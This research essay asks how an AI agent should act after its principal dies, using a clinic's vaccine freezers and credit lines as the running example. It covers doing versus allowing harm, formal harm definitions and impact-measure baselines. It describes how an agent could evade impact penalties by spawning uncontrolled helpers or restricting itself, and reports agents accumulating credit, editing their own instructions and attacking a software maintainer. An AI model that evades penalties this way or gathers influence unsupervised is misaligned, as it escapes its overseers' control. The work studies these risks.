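In a 2020 online discussion of baselines, a reader asked Victoria Krakovna, who had led the gridworld study, whether impact measures distinguish between killing someone by doing nothing and not killing someone by doing nothing. She answered that they don't. She explained that doing nothing can be seen as analogous to never having been deployed, and that if someone dies in a world without the agent, the death is not the agent's responsibility or part of its impact. She also suspected that the reader's intuition came partly from the word "killing", which already implies responsibility.

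This answer works for the clinic's second freezer, where the 30 doses would have spoiled without the agent. It doesn't settle the case of the first freezer, because the nurse would still be keeping its 100 doses cold if the clinic had never installed the agent.

An agent that halts has not necessarily ruined those 100 doses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives two examples in which what would have happened without someone is a poor guide to what they did. In one, an SS officer called Franz tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same moment, but Franz still killed the man. In the other, a king refuses to feed his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance, and the brother starves. The king only let him die, even though the brother would have inherited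 the throne and lived if the king had never existed. The agent's presence displaced the nurse, much as the king's displaced his brother.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett objects that someone who stands by could have prevented the harm, whereas someone who is absent has made no choice. He thinks only a muddle could make "I could have prevented it, but I did not" seem much like "I had nothing to do with it". His objection applies to the second freezer as well as the first, because an agent that halts could have reset both.

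### Doing harm and allowing harm

Many philosophers hold that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a survey of attempts to draw this distinction, gives the example of a rescuer driving two badly injured men to hospital. If a third man is trapped in the path of a rolling boulder, and stopping to free him would mean the other two die, the rescuer may drive on. But if the boulder is blocking the road, the rescuer may not push it onto the trapped man to get through, even though the result would be the same, with two people saved and one dead.

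People can do harm without acting, so an agent that halts may do harm rather than merely allow it. Philippa Foot, who began the modern debate in 1967, points out that an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance and doesn't merely allow it to be spoiled. Bennett imagines a man who finds himself sitting on the chest of a woman who will suffocate if he stays still. A halted agent would be in a similar position if it held the only login to the freezer's controls, because the nurse could not reset the freezer even if she noticed that it was warm.

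Foot looks instead at how a person is related to the sequence of events that leads to the harm. People do harm if they start the sequence, or keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm if they fail to stop the sequence, or if they remove something that would have stopped it. The agent did not start whatever makes the freezers warm up, so by this test halting allows the vaccine to spoil. But it did start the sequence that ends with the clinic paying for the order.

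Warren Quinn describes a case much like that of the clinic's freezers. A helpful man usually refuels his aged neighbour's furnace before it runs out. One day he rushes off to save some friends, has no time to refuel it, and the neighbour dies. Quinn counts this as allowing the death, although it seems odd to say that the neighbour was already in danger before the man left. The clinic's agent has no friends to save, so it lacks the man's excuse, but that doesn't make its halt a doing.

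### Withdrawing protection

*Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (McMahan, 1993) examines cases in which someone removes a protection. In one, a person jumps from a burning building toward a self-standing net that a firefighter has placed below. An enemy who removes the net kills the jumper, but McMahan thinks the firefighter merely lets the jumper die by moving it to catch two other people.

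*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* explains McMahan's rule for people who remove a protection. They merely allow the resulting harm if they provided the protection themselves and it is either not yet in operation or not self-sustaining, meaning that it needs something more from them to keep working. Otherwise they do harm. In the original article, McMahan also required that, to merely allow harm, they not be causally responsible for the victim's need for protection.

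The second freezer meets all these conditions. The agent provides the protection, which lasts only while the daily resets continue, and the doses were already going to spoil when the agent began looking after them. If it halts, it only allows the loss. McMahan was writing about human lives, so the comparison concerns the patients who would have received the vaccine.

The first freezer also depends on daily resets that the agent provides. But its 100 doses need the agent only because the nurse no longer comes, so the verdict depends on who is responsible for her absence. Suppose someone takes down a fire crew's net, puts up his own, and later removes that one too. Although the second net was his, he has left the jumper without protection that was there before he came. In the clinic, the owner ended the nurse's checks, and the agent would end the resets that replaced them. The agent would share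 the responsibility if it had told the nurse that she no longer needed to check.

McMahan later relaxed the condition about causal responsibility, according to *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005), a critical article on his book *The Ethics of Killing*. If a man infects someone and then disconnects the life support he has been providing, the disconnection lets the victim die rather than killing them, but it also lets the earlier infection become a killing. By the same reasoning, halting would allow the vaccine to spoil and would make the owner's decision to reassign the nurse harmful.

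The 2005 article also criticises the rule itself. McMahan treats a protection as needing more from its provider if it uses the provider's resources, even if the provider doesn't have to do anything further. The critics suspect that he is really asking whether the provider has a right to withdraw the protection, which is the kind of moral question the rule was meant to exclude. They add that, under this rule, an owner who empties his aquarium lets the fish he bred die but kills one that had slipped in from the sea. The same objection applies to the two freezers, because the agent omits the same reset on the same morning but may be responsible for only one of the losses.

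People are usually allowed to withdraw their own help, partly because helping takes their time, effort or property. The clinic's agent owns none of the things that keep the vaccine cold, and as far as we know it gives up nothing by carrying on. Frances Kamm, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, argues that the reasons for distinguishing between doing and allowing harm may apply differently to machines. Reasons based on the victim's moral status still apply, because a machine can wrong a victim just as a person can. Reasons based on the agent's personal point of view might not apply to a machine without subjective experience, which would then have less excuse than a person for letting harm happen.

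The critics propose a simpler test, under which you let something happen if it would also have happened had you made no decision. Someone sheltering from a blizzard lets himself die if he stops feeding the fire, but causes his own death if he walks out into the snow. By this test, an agent that stops resetting a freezer lets the vaccine spoil, but it would cause the spoilage if it had set up an automatic daily reset and switched it off while closing down. A plain halt leaves such a reset running, so only a badly planned wind-down risks causing harm this way.

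### The order already placed

In the case of the order, the agent has no protection to withdraw. It started the process itself, and halting lets that process finish. Philosophers call this letting yourself do harm. In their standard example, a woman poisons a teapot in the morning, and a man will drink from it in the afternoon unless she warns him. If she says nothing, she lets her earlier act become a killing, though she does not commit a second act of poisoning.

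Nathan Hanna places this example between doing and allowing harm. If the woman can either warn her victim or save five strangers from drowning, he thinks she must warn the victim, although she would normally have to save the larger number. But he thinks she may not drive over an unconscious person to deliver the warning in time, even if five people are about to drink the tea. This middle position has proved hard to justify. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, report Hanna's view that promising explanations of why failing to warn is worse than allowing harm tend to imply that it is as bad as doing harm, while promising explanations of why it is less bad than doing harm tend to imply that it is no worse than allowing harm.

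If Hanna is right, the agent has a stronger reason to deal with its own order than to prevent an equal loss that it had no part in. That reason does not justify every means, so the agent may write to the supplier but may not break into the supplier's accounts. This assumes that the payment would be harmful. The owner authorised the agent to buy supplies, and if the clinic still needs them, there may be no harm to prevent.

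### The view that only outcomes count

Some philosophers deny that the difference between doing and allowing matters in itself. Rachels, in *Killing and Starving to Death*, maintains that letting people die is just as bad as killing them. His best-known argument compares two men who want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels expects us to find the two men's conduct equally bad, and concludes that if most killings are worse than most cases of letting die, the reason must be something other than the difference between killing and letting die.

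A pair of cases may not be enough to show this. Shelly Kagan points out that the argument assumes each factor always adds the same amount to an act's wrongness, but the difference might matter in some circumstances and not in others. Quinn replies that the distinction concerns what it takes to justify an act. An unjustified killing and an unjustified failure to rescue can be equally wicked, even if the killing is much harder to justify.

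McMahan himself suspected that the intuitions behind the distinction might be less well grounded than we would like. In a closing passage, quoted on the web page *doing and allowing*, he doubts that how someone brings about an outcome on a single occasion could matter more than a whole human life.

A view that counts only outcomes favours whatever leaves the most usable vaccine, so the agent should look after both freezers or find someone who will, no matter who displaced the nurse. But such a view treats failing to prevent harm as no better than causing it, so the agent also has a reason to deal with a warm freezer at the pharmacy next door, and with any other harm it can find. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* warns that morality without the distinction between doing and allowing harm might require constant sacrifice from people. Without it, an agent that nobody can correct would have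 an open-ended reason to intervene, which defenders of continuation presumably don't want.

The distinction between doing and allowing harm can also favour halting too strongly. Mogensen and MacAskill argue that if doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, we should be as passive as possible, because almost anything we do may cause some unforeseeable harm in the distant future. For an agent without a principal, this would be a general argument for halting, but they intend the conclusion as a problem for the distinction. Charlotte Unruh avoids the problem by holding that doing harm is harder to justify only if the behaviour increases somebody's risk of harm, judged in advance, which resetting a freezer doesn't appear to do.

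### Formal definitions of harm

Researchers have also tried to define harm precisely enough for a machine to calculate. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) begins with a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. A second treatment cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so the survival rate is the same. But half of the patients it kills, or 10% of those treated, would have recovered without it. Doctors prefer the first treatment because it doesn't kill patients who would have recovered.

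To capture the difference, Richens and colleagues compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action:

harm = the expected value of max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

U is how good the outcome is for the person affected. The expectation allows for uncertainty about what would have happened, given everything that did happen. In the medical example the default is no treatment, so the safer treatment has a harm of 0 and the other has a harm of 0.1.

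For the first freezer, let U be 1 if the 100 doses stay good and 0 if they spoil, and suppose for now that nobody else will reset the freezer. The agent halts and the doses spoil. If the default is to do nothing, the agent has followed it, so the harm is max(0, 0 − 0) = 0. If the default is the daily reset, the harm is max(0, 1 − 0) = 1. Richens and colleagues also reach opposite verdicts by changing only the default in a single causal model. In their example, a woman doesn't give a man a set of golf clubs. If she had merely thought of giving them to him as a present, she has failed to benefit him. If she works in a golf shop and he has already paid for them, she has harmed him.

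The choice of default can also change what the agent does. Richens and colleagues propose that an agent maximise U − λ × harm, where λ now measures its aversion to causing harm. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the nurse has quietly taken over the first freezer, and that two resets on one day would ruin the doses. Resetting then keeps the doses good with a probability of 0.6, and halting with a probability of 0.4. With λ at 1, the expected values are:

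| Default action | If the agent resets | If the agent halts |
|---|---|---|
| Halting | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 |
| Resetting | 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 |

The agent halts if halting is the default, even though resetting is more likely to save the vaccine, and resets if resetting is the default. Under this definition the default action can never count as harmful, so a designer who makes halting the default has already decided that halting does no harm. The stepwise baseline has the same defect when used to measure impact.

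Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to this feature. If a doctor prescribes the recommended drug and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction, the doctor has harmed the patient, even though prescribing it was the obvious default. They replace the default action with a default utility, d, which is a level of well-being to compare the outcome with. An action or an omission harms someone if it meets two conditions:

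1. The outcome is worse for that person than d.
2. The agent's behaviour, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one.

An agent that halts at the first freezer meets the second condition, because the doses spoil and a reset would have kept them good. Whether it meets the first depends on the default, d. Spoiled doses have a value of 0, which is below the default if d is 1, so halting is harmful. If d is 0, the same outcome is no worse than the default, and halting harms nobody.

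Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing d, and they see the open disagreement this allows as an advantage. Their examples suggest that the choice depends heavily on what people are used to. Withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. A golfer who keeps a set of clubs for himself doesn't harm his friend, unless the friend is his long-serving caddy and has been given a set at the start of every season.

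For the first freezer, d is 1, because the clinic had cold vaccine before the agent came. The second freezer is more like the caddy's clubs. Nobody could have expected those 30 doses to last, so d may have begun at 0. But if the agent has kept them cold for long enough, the clinic may have scheduled patients for them. In that case d could have risen to 1, and the agent's past reliability would have made its halt harmful.

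The verdict also depends on which alternatives the model includes. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob, to avoid hitting a stationary car, which would have injured him more severely. If those are the only options, the car has harmed Bob but not strictly harmed him, because they call harm strict only when the alternative would have been no worse. Bob objects that the car could have alerted him, and believes he would then have avoided both collisions. If he is right, adding that option to the model makes the harm strict. Similarly, a halt can't be defended on the ground that continuing would have bankrupted the clinic once the model includes the option of messaging the nurse.

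### Least impact and least responsibility

The act with the least impact can differ from the act for which the agent bears the least responsibility. Suppose the nurse used to reset the first freezer by pressing a button, but the agent can reset it only by cutting power to the whole building, which would ruin 20 doses in a neighbouring pharmacy. If impact is measured against a world in which nobody deployed the agent, resetting scores 20 and halting scores 100, so resetting has less impact. But by resetting the freezer the agent would do harm to the pharmacy, whereas by halting it would arguably only allow the clinic's vaccine to spoil. To bear the least responsibility, the agent would have to halt, as the rescuer must when the boulder is blocking the road.

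Ingmar Persson calls it "repulsive moral self-indulgence" to care especially about one's own violations of other people's rights. The charge seems fair against an agent that let a thousand doses spoil to avoid damaging one. It is less persuasive in the pharmacy example, where someone else would suffer a loss for the agent's good result without having agreed to it.

Minimising the agent's responsibility for harm favours halting only where the alternatives do harm. Asking the nurse to take over both freezers harms nobody, so the distinction between doing and allowing harm gives the agent no reason to stay silent. The agent also has a reason to contact the supplier, because it had a part in placing the order. Minimising responsibility therefore supports a short wind-down at least as well as a halt. It also permits harmless resets while the agent waits for an answer, but not new credit lines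 that others may have to repay.

Least impact supports halting under the two no-op baselines. If the baseline is a clinic that never had the agent, least impact supports handing over the first freezer and letting the 30 doses in the second spoil. Someone who cares only about outcomes would keep those doses cold, and so would someone who thinks the clinic has come to rely on them. The law's duty to finish urgent work comes closest to the reliance view, because it depends on whether stopping would be dangerous, not on whether the danger would have existed anyway.

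## Does continuing unsupervised extend the agent's influence?

The clinic's agent needs its login to the freezer controls to keep the vaccine cold, and a payment card to restock the clinic. If the agent continues, it keeps both, and if its instructions tell it to open a credit line every week, it also gains more credit each time. It can gain influence this way without wanting it, through ordinary work that a living owner would have checked now and then.

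### Influence from routine work

Suppose the clinic takes in 50 units of money a week and the agent spends 45. The owner used to withdraw the difference, but after the owner's death nobody does, so within a year the agent controls an extra 260 units. Each supplier contract the agent renews commits the clinic for another term. A new supplier may require a new account, with a password that only the agent has. If the work grows, the agent may start a second agent to share it. Later choices also build on earlier ones that nobody reviewed.

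Permissions tend to outlast the reason for granting them. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), most organisations treat agents like service accounts, the logins that programs use to reach other programs. Developers create long-lived credentials for these accounts and give them standing permissions, and nobody reviews either. This is riskier with an agent because it chooses its actions as it runs and can delegate to other agents.

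An agent can gain abilities when other people change its tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes "tool-set drift", in which an agent approved to read a calendar later gains access to email, files or payments, although nobody has deployed a new version. The paper recommends a fresh approval whenever a tool is added or changed, or the agent delegates to a sub-agent. If an agent had lost its principal, nobody could give that approval, so the rule would limit the agent to the tools it already had.

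### Maintaining and expanding

An agent can continue a process without extending its influence. The agent is maintaining the process if it will be able to do roughly the same things next month as today, as when it resets a freezer, and expanding the process if it will be able to do more, as when it opens a credit line.

Renewals are harder to classify. Suppose the agent's login expires on Friday and the agent can renew it. Renewing adds nothing to what the agent can do today, but it lets the agent keep acting next week, when it otherwise couldn't. Under a strict rule, the agent could use the access it has but neither renew nor add to it, so its influence could only shrink. The drawback is that the freezer resets would also end on Friday.

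*GenericAgent* (2026) gives a practical example of limits on what an agent may do unsupervised. The system starts an unsupervised session when its user has been away for more than 30 minutes. In an overnight demonstration, it chose its own tasks from built-in routines for checking the computer and improving itself. Its policy allowed inspection, reports, new tools and reversible maintenance on the local machine, but not payments, publication or destructive changes.

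This policy would stop the clinic's agent from borrowing, but also from paying for vaccine. It lets the agent make tools, which may expand its abilities. That risk is small overnight, because the user will be back to check the tools in the morning. For an agent without a principal, it would be safer to allow payments on a fixed list of bills, up to a limit, and to forbid new tools.

### Why limit the agent's own power?

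Turner came to see limiting the agent's power as the main purpose of impact measures, ahead of preventing smaller damage such as broken vases. He conjectures that an agent with the wrong goals causes catastrophes mainly because taking power from people helps it achieve those goals. If so, an agent that gains little power has little reason to cause a catastrophe. A designer can penalise gains in power without knowing what people value, and people who keep their own power can switch the agent off if they dislike what it is doing.

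Principal loss removes that last protection, at least until somebody else takes charge. The size of the agent's influence then matters more, because it limits how much harm an uncorrected mistake can do. Turner also acknowledges that the penalty holds back an agent with good goals as much as one with bad ones.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) supports part of the argument by proving that, in a range of situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids deactivation. For example, suppose an agent can end up in one of five states, and it is running in four of them and switched off in the fifth. If each state gets a random reward from the same distribution, there is an 80% chance that the best state is one of the four in which the agent is running.

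The theorems cover a wide range of decision-making procedures, but they concern mathematical models, not existing agents. Turner has since warned against equating the reward used in training with the trained system's goal. The theorems are therefore weak evidence about whether a language-model agent would seek power after losing its principal. The clinic's agent, however, gains credit just by following instructions, whatever goals its training gave it.

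### The attainable utility experiments

The attainable utility penalty, which charges an agent for changes in how well it could pursue a set of other goals, was an early attempt to limit such gains. In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested it in five grid worlds. Each world had one side effect to avoid:

- pushing a crate into a corner where nobody can get it out
- bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth
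- disabling an off-switch
- putting a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt
- blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

The agent received a reward of 1 for completing its task. The researchers also kept a performance score, which the agent never saw, and subtracted 2 from it for the side effect. An episode lasted at most 20 steps. Thirty randomly generated reward functions represented the other goals.

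The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time. Most versions planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. A "model-free" version learned by trial and error over 6,000 episodes and compared each action with a single no-op. The table shows which versions achieved the best possible outcome.

| Version | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
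| Full method: stepwise baseline, gains and losses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Initial inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model-free | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

In the off-switch world, the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables the switch, so the agent can't reach its goal without disabling it. The best outcome is for the agent to leave the task undone. Agents using either of the two versions that counted only losses, one of which was relative reachability, disabled the switch.

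This is good evidence that a measure has to count gains to limit an agent's influence. But staying on is one large gain, made in a single move. None of the five worlds let an agent build up influence in small steps over months, and all the agents were following a built-in penalty. Turner's thesis extends the method to more complex worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. In these simulations too, no agent has lost its principal.

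### Ten small gains

The stepwise baseline helped the full method pass all five tests, but it handles slow accumulation poorly. Suppose the clinic's agent has no credit lines when the owner dies, then opens one worth 10 each week for ten weeks. In week ten, the stepwise baseline is a clinic where the agent already has nine lines, so the new one counts as a change of 10. The clinic where the agent was never deployed has none of these lines, so the change measured against it is 100.

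| Week | What the agent does | Credit it then holds | Stepwise score for the week | Never-deployed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the first line | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | Opens the fifth line | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| 10 | Opens the tenth line | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 11 | Nothing | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 11, alternatively | Closes all ten lines | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The ten weekly stepwise scores also add up to 100, so the information is not lost. The problem arises when the agent, or software that checks it, judges each decision by itself. Suppose a new line is worth 2 to the agent's task and λ is 0.1. The stepwise penalty is 1, so opening a new line is worthwhile in each of the ten weeks. If the agent is instead penalized every week for its distance from the never-deployed clinic, the first line adds a penalty of 1 for each of the ten weeks it stays open, or 10 in total, so the agent doesn't open it.

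The last two rows of the table matter most for principal loss. Once the agent has the credit, the penalty under the stepwise baseline is 0 for keeping it and 100 for giving it up. The baseline now includes the earlier gains, so a penalty on absolute changes discourages the agent from giving them up. Penalising only gains would remove the penalty for closing the credit lines, but the agent still wouldn't be penalised for keeping them.

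The scaling that Turner and colleagues use makes accumulation cheaper still. They divide the penalty by the total the agent could attain after a no-op, so that the arbitrary size of the reward functions doesn't affect the result:

penalised reward = task reward − λ × (penalty / total attainable after a no-op)

If what the agent can attain is proportional to its spending power, and it had 100 to spend before it opened any lines, the first line counts as 10/100, or 0.10, and the tenth as 10/190, or about 0.05. After a year of weekly openings, the 52nd counts as 10/610, or less than 0.02. The more the agent has, the smaller the penalty for the next gain. Turner noticed this problem and later proposed a different divisor.

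A simple limit on total credit avoids most of these difficulties. If the owner had capped the total at 50, the agent would have had to stop after the fifth line, however small each step looked. Such a limit needs a fixed starting point, and somebody has to choose what to count.

### Passing power to a subagent

An agent can also keep its own score low while another agent gains power on its behalf. Stuart Armstrong develops this objection in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). In his example, a robot earns a reward if any robot reaches a blue button, and its own power is measured by how quickly it could reach a red button.

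If the red button is n steps away, the robot's attainable utility is γⁿ. With γ at 0.9, that is about 0.35 at ten steps and 0.90 at one step. The short route to the blue button passes right beside the red one, so a robot that starts ten steps from the red button and takes this route incurs a penalty of about 0.55, the increase in its attainable utility. If it builds a second robot and sends that one instead, the first robot stays ten steps from the red button, so its penalty is 0.

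The trick works only if the builder gives up some control. If the builder could order the second robot onto the red button, it could reach the button through that robot, and its attainable utility would rise. A penalty on gains can therefore reward an agent for releasing a helper that it can't command.

The stepwise baseline makes evasion even easier. The builder programs the helper to wait for two turns and then act without restriction. Building and activating the helper doesn't change how fast the builder could reach the red button, so it incurs no penalty. From then on, the builder takes only no-ops, which incur no penalty no matter what the helper does. Inaction rollouts constrain the helper somewhat, because the builder's actual behaviour then matches its behaviour in the rollout.

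Penalties on losses are harder to evade. If the helper needs the builder's only pair of legs, for instance, the builder can no longer reach the red button and incurs a penalty. If the penalty uses absolute differences, an agent has to avoid both gains and losses. Armstrong expects that a capable agent could still do this, much as a person can carry very little cash but keep a bank card. He adds that the agent doesn't need a helper, because it can lower its score by restricting its own future actions. A robot that made itself unable to turn could walk past the red button without gaining any ability to reach it.

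Turner tried to solve this problem by penalising increases in the agent's ability to do its own main task, since the agent would have little reason to build a helper that didn't improve that ability. Armstrong replied that once the helper exists, the agent can still avoid the penalty by taking no-ops. Turner accepted that his other improvements had not solved the problem, but he did not think it was necessarily unsolvable.

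Suppose the clinic's agent starts a helper and then halts, and the helper opens credit lines in its own name. After ten weeks the helper holds 100 in credit. A measure of what the first agent could achieve by itself might not change, but a direct count of all credit taken out since the agent arrived would still be 100, because it includes credit in any name. Armstrong's objection is therefore strongest against measures of an agent's own abilities.

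Counting an agent's helpers directly requires identifying them, and Armstrong doubts that a general definition of a subagent is possible. He asks how a measure would distinguish a subagent from a boulder the agent has set rolling. Helpers are easier to identify in business software, which can record which agent started which. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* includes the right to create sub-agents among the details to register for each agent. Such a register would still miss an outside service that the agent had hired under contract.

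### What agents do when left running

Evidence is mixed on whether language-model agents would build up influence in this way. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents around the clock on their own virtual machines, with email, file storage and unrestricted command-line access. Twenty researchers spent two weeks looking for the agents' weaknesses. The software prompted each agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, and agents could also schedule their own tasks.

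The agents had the means to extend their own work but very rarely used them. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told them to act autonomously. This passivity may have been partly technical, because scheduled tasks often failed to run until a software update during the study. One agent kept answering emails it had already answered, but only because nobody had told it when to stop.

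Repetition of this kind can last a long time without having much effect. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* describes another part of the study, in which two agents were told to relay messages to each other. They kept going for at least nine days and developed their own coordination protocol. In that time they used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or fewer than 7,000 a day.

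The agents did accumulate written material. The dashboard published with *Agents of Chaos* counts 707 file edits by three of the agents over 22 days, about two per session, and 71 of these changed a long-term memory file. The agents could also rewrite their own operating instructions. Such edits don't give an agent money or access, but they can change how it uses what it already has.

After Scott Shambaugh, who maintains the software library Matplotlib, rejected an AI agent's code, the agent attacked him in a blog post, and he investigated it. Activity records in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) show that the agent worked for 59 hours without a long break. Its anonymous operator later described giving it "five to ten word replies with min supervision". The operator had told it to find software projects, submit changes to them and manage its own schedule, so expansion was part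 of its instructions. The agent could also edit the file that set its personality, and the operator could not say when certain lines had been added to that file.

The operator let the agent run for six more days after the post, which shows how long an agent can keep going with little attention. But nobody can check the operator's account, and Shambaugh gives a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. Somebody could also still switch the agent off.

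Other agents slow down unless something prompts them. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents ran by themselves for tens of hours, but after a few hours they became less active and often fell into idle loops. The researchers restarted each session every hour and automatically asked an agent not to stop whenever it ended its turn. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), the software likewise called the model again as soon as it finished a response, so the experiment never depended on the model deciding to continue.

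Whether an agent continues may therefore depend less on the model than on the timers and automatic messages around it, which don't stop when a principal dies. An agent that would otherwise fall idle can go on opening credit lines for as long as it receives weekly reminders to do so.

These studies measured hours of activity, file edits and tokens. They did not track the money, credentials or helpers an agent gained over time, and none involved an agent that had lost its principal. The growth of the clinic agent's influence is an inference from its instructions, supported by how organisations manage permissions. The inference is fairly safe if the instructions call for new credit, but much less safe for an agent that only resets freezers.

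### What a halt leaves in place

Halting stops the agent from adding to its influence but doesn't remove the influence it already has. If the clinic's agent halts after ten weeks, its credit lines stay open, its login still works, and its standing orders and helpers continue. An agent that somebody could restart tomorrow still has nearly all of its influence, and anyone who obtains its login has much of that influence too.

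After ten more weeks, an agent that kept opening lines would have 200 in credit, a halted one would still have 100, and one that had closed its unused lines in a bounded wind-down would have none. If a helper has been opening lines in the meantime, the halted agent's 100 understates what its work has led to.

Some of this influence fades by itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends giving each agent its own identity, with credentials that last only minutes and renew automatically. If renewal stopped when the agent halted, a stolen credential would soon be useless. But if renewal continued, the halted agent would still have access it wasn't using.

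*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) separates revocation, which ends an agent's active session, from deprovisioning, which permanently removes its identity and all its privileges. Deprovisioning deletes the agent from every access list and transfers or shuts down whatever it owns. If an organisation skips this step, the agent's privileges remain without an owner, and an attacker can use them to get in. The paper states this as a principle and gives no figures for how often it happens.

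A halt does even less than revocation to end the agent's access, because the agent's session can stay open. The agent could close its credit lines before halting, but it usually can't delete its own identity from the systems that recognise it, and an agent with that power would already have a good deal of influence. For a personal agent, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* expects the user to start removing access by deleting the agent or withdrawing its permissions. If the user has died, the access remains until the company that runs the platform, or an heir who knows about the agent, removes it.

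## Who sets the default, and can the agent apply it?

An agent that has lost its principal uses its access according to its default until a company or an heir removes that access. Research on impact measures offers little guidance on where the default should come from. In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues call the default course of action the baseline policy and say that choosing one is "outside the scope of this work". A designer can choose a baseline while there is a principal to consult, but after principal loss the agent has only what somebody chose earlier.

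### What the future-tasks method leaves open

The agent judges which future tasks remain possible by simulating one at random moments and when the current task ends. The simulated task is to reach a state picked at random from all possible states, and the agent earns γⁿ if that state is n steps away. This reward alone would lead the agent to take the sushi, because once somebody eats it, every future task involving it becomes impossible.

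Krakovna and colleagues therefore add a second simulated agent, which has followed the baseline policy from the start for the same number of steps. Both agents head for the goal, and whichever arrives first waits for the other. In a deterministic world the task then earns

min(γⁿ, γⁿ′)

where n is the number of steps for the actual agent and n′ the number for the simulated one. A goal that either of them cannot reach earns 0.

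Suppose the future task is to give a patient a dose from the clinic's first freezer. If the vaccine is good, the task takes two steps and, with γ at 0.9, is worth 0.81. If the baseline policy is to take no-ops, the simulated agent finds spoiled vaccine, so the task earns 0 whether or not the actual agent resets the freezer. If the baseline policy is the daily reset, the task earns 0.81 when the actual agent resets the freezer and 0 when it stops, so only this baseline gives the agent a reason to protect the vaccine.

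The baseline policy changed the experiments' results only in the sushi world, because nothing in the other worlds moved unless the agent moved it. In the sushi world, the policy reduced interference from once per episode to zero, or from 0.64 times per episode to 0.05 when a neural network estimated the values of future tasks. The clinic is more like the sushi world, since freezers warm up and payments fall due even if the agent does nothing.

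An agent without a principal arguably has no current task to justify departing from the baseline policy, so any departure would count as interference. That includes resetting the freezer if the baseline is idleness, or halting if the baseline is the daily routine. Whoever picks the baseline policy therefore in effect decides what the agent does after it loses its principal.

Krakovna and colleagues intended the policy to represent what happens by default, "rather than a safe course of action". A designer who turns the policy into an instruction for an agent without a principal still has to check that following it is safe.

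### Candidates for the baseline policy

The simplest candidate is a universal no-op. On the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said that a no-op is usually well defined in toy environments, but that in the real world "doing nothing is not so well defined". For the clinic's agent, doing nothing could mean making no tool calls, ending the program or closing the login, and each would affect the agent's helpers and standing orders differently.

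The agent also has to predict what a no-op leads to. Krakovna and colleagues had their agent learn this from the no-ops it had tried, and assume that nothing would change in states where it had not tried one. This worked about as well as an exact model in their gridworlds. But the clinic's agent has never skipped a reset, so the same assumption would lead it to predict that the vaccine stays cold without one.

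Experts could instead write a simple policy known to be safe, as Lindner and colleagues suggest. The clinic's closing list is one example. Such a policy includes judgements about what matters, which may be unavoidable. Krakovna told AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of what people value. A written policy at least lets the owner see those judgements and correct them in time.

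Turner has suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what should normally happen, and comparing each of the agent's actions with it. A simple model trained on the clinic's records would learn to reset the freezers every day. It would also learn to open a credit line every week, because the records cover what the agent did, not what the owner would have wanted it to keep doing alone. A model trained only on records from before the agent arrived would not learn to open credit lines, but it would not learn to reset the second freezer either.

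Another candidate is an inaction baseline that restarts whenever the principal approves the current state. This extends Krakovna's idea of restarting the baseline at each reward to a case she did not discuss. If the last approval came at time a, the baseline at time t is Iᵗ⁻ᵃ(sₐ), the state that would have resulted if the agent had taken only no-ops since then. If the owner reviewed the accounts in March and died in May, the credit lines from before the review are part of the baseline and the later ones count as impact. The approval has to be explicit, because if silence counted, the agent could treat everything it did after the owner's death as approved.

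The table shows what the agent would do in the clinic if it stayed as close as possible to each baseline, assuming the agent placed the order after the owner's last review.

| Baseline policy | First freezer | Order for 40 | Credit lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-ops from now on | Stop resetting it | Let it go through | Open no more |
| Policy written by experts | Reset it until the nurse takes over | Ask the supplier to postpone payment | Open no more |
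| "Dumber" policy trained on the agent's records | Keep resetting it | Let it go through | Open another each week |
| No-ops since the last approval | Stop resetting it | Cancel it | Close those opened since the review |

Restarting at the last approval handles the credit lines well but still abandons the vaccine, because in that baseline nobody has reset the freezer since the review. If the baseline ran the approved routine forward instead of no-ops, the agent would keep resetting the freezer, and would go on borrowing only if the owner had approved that too.
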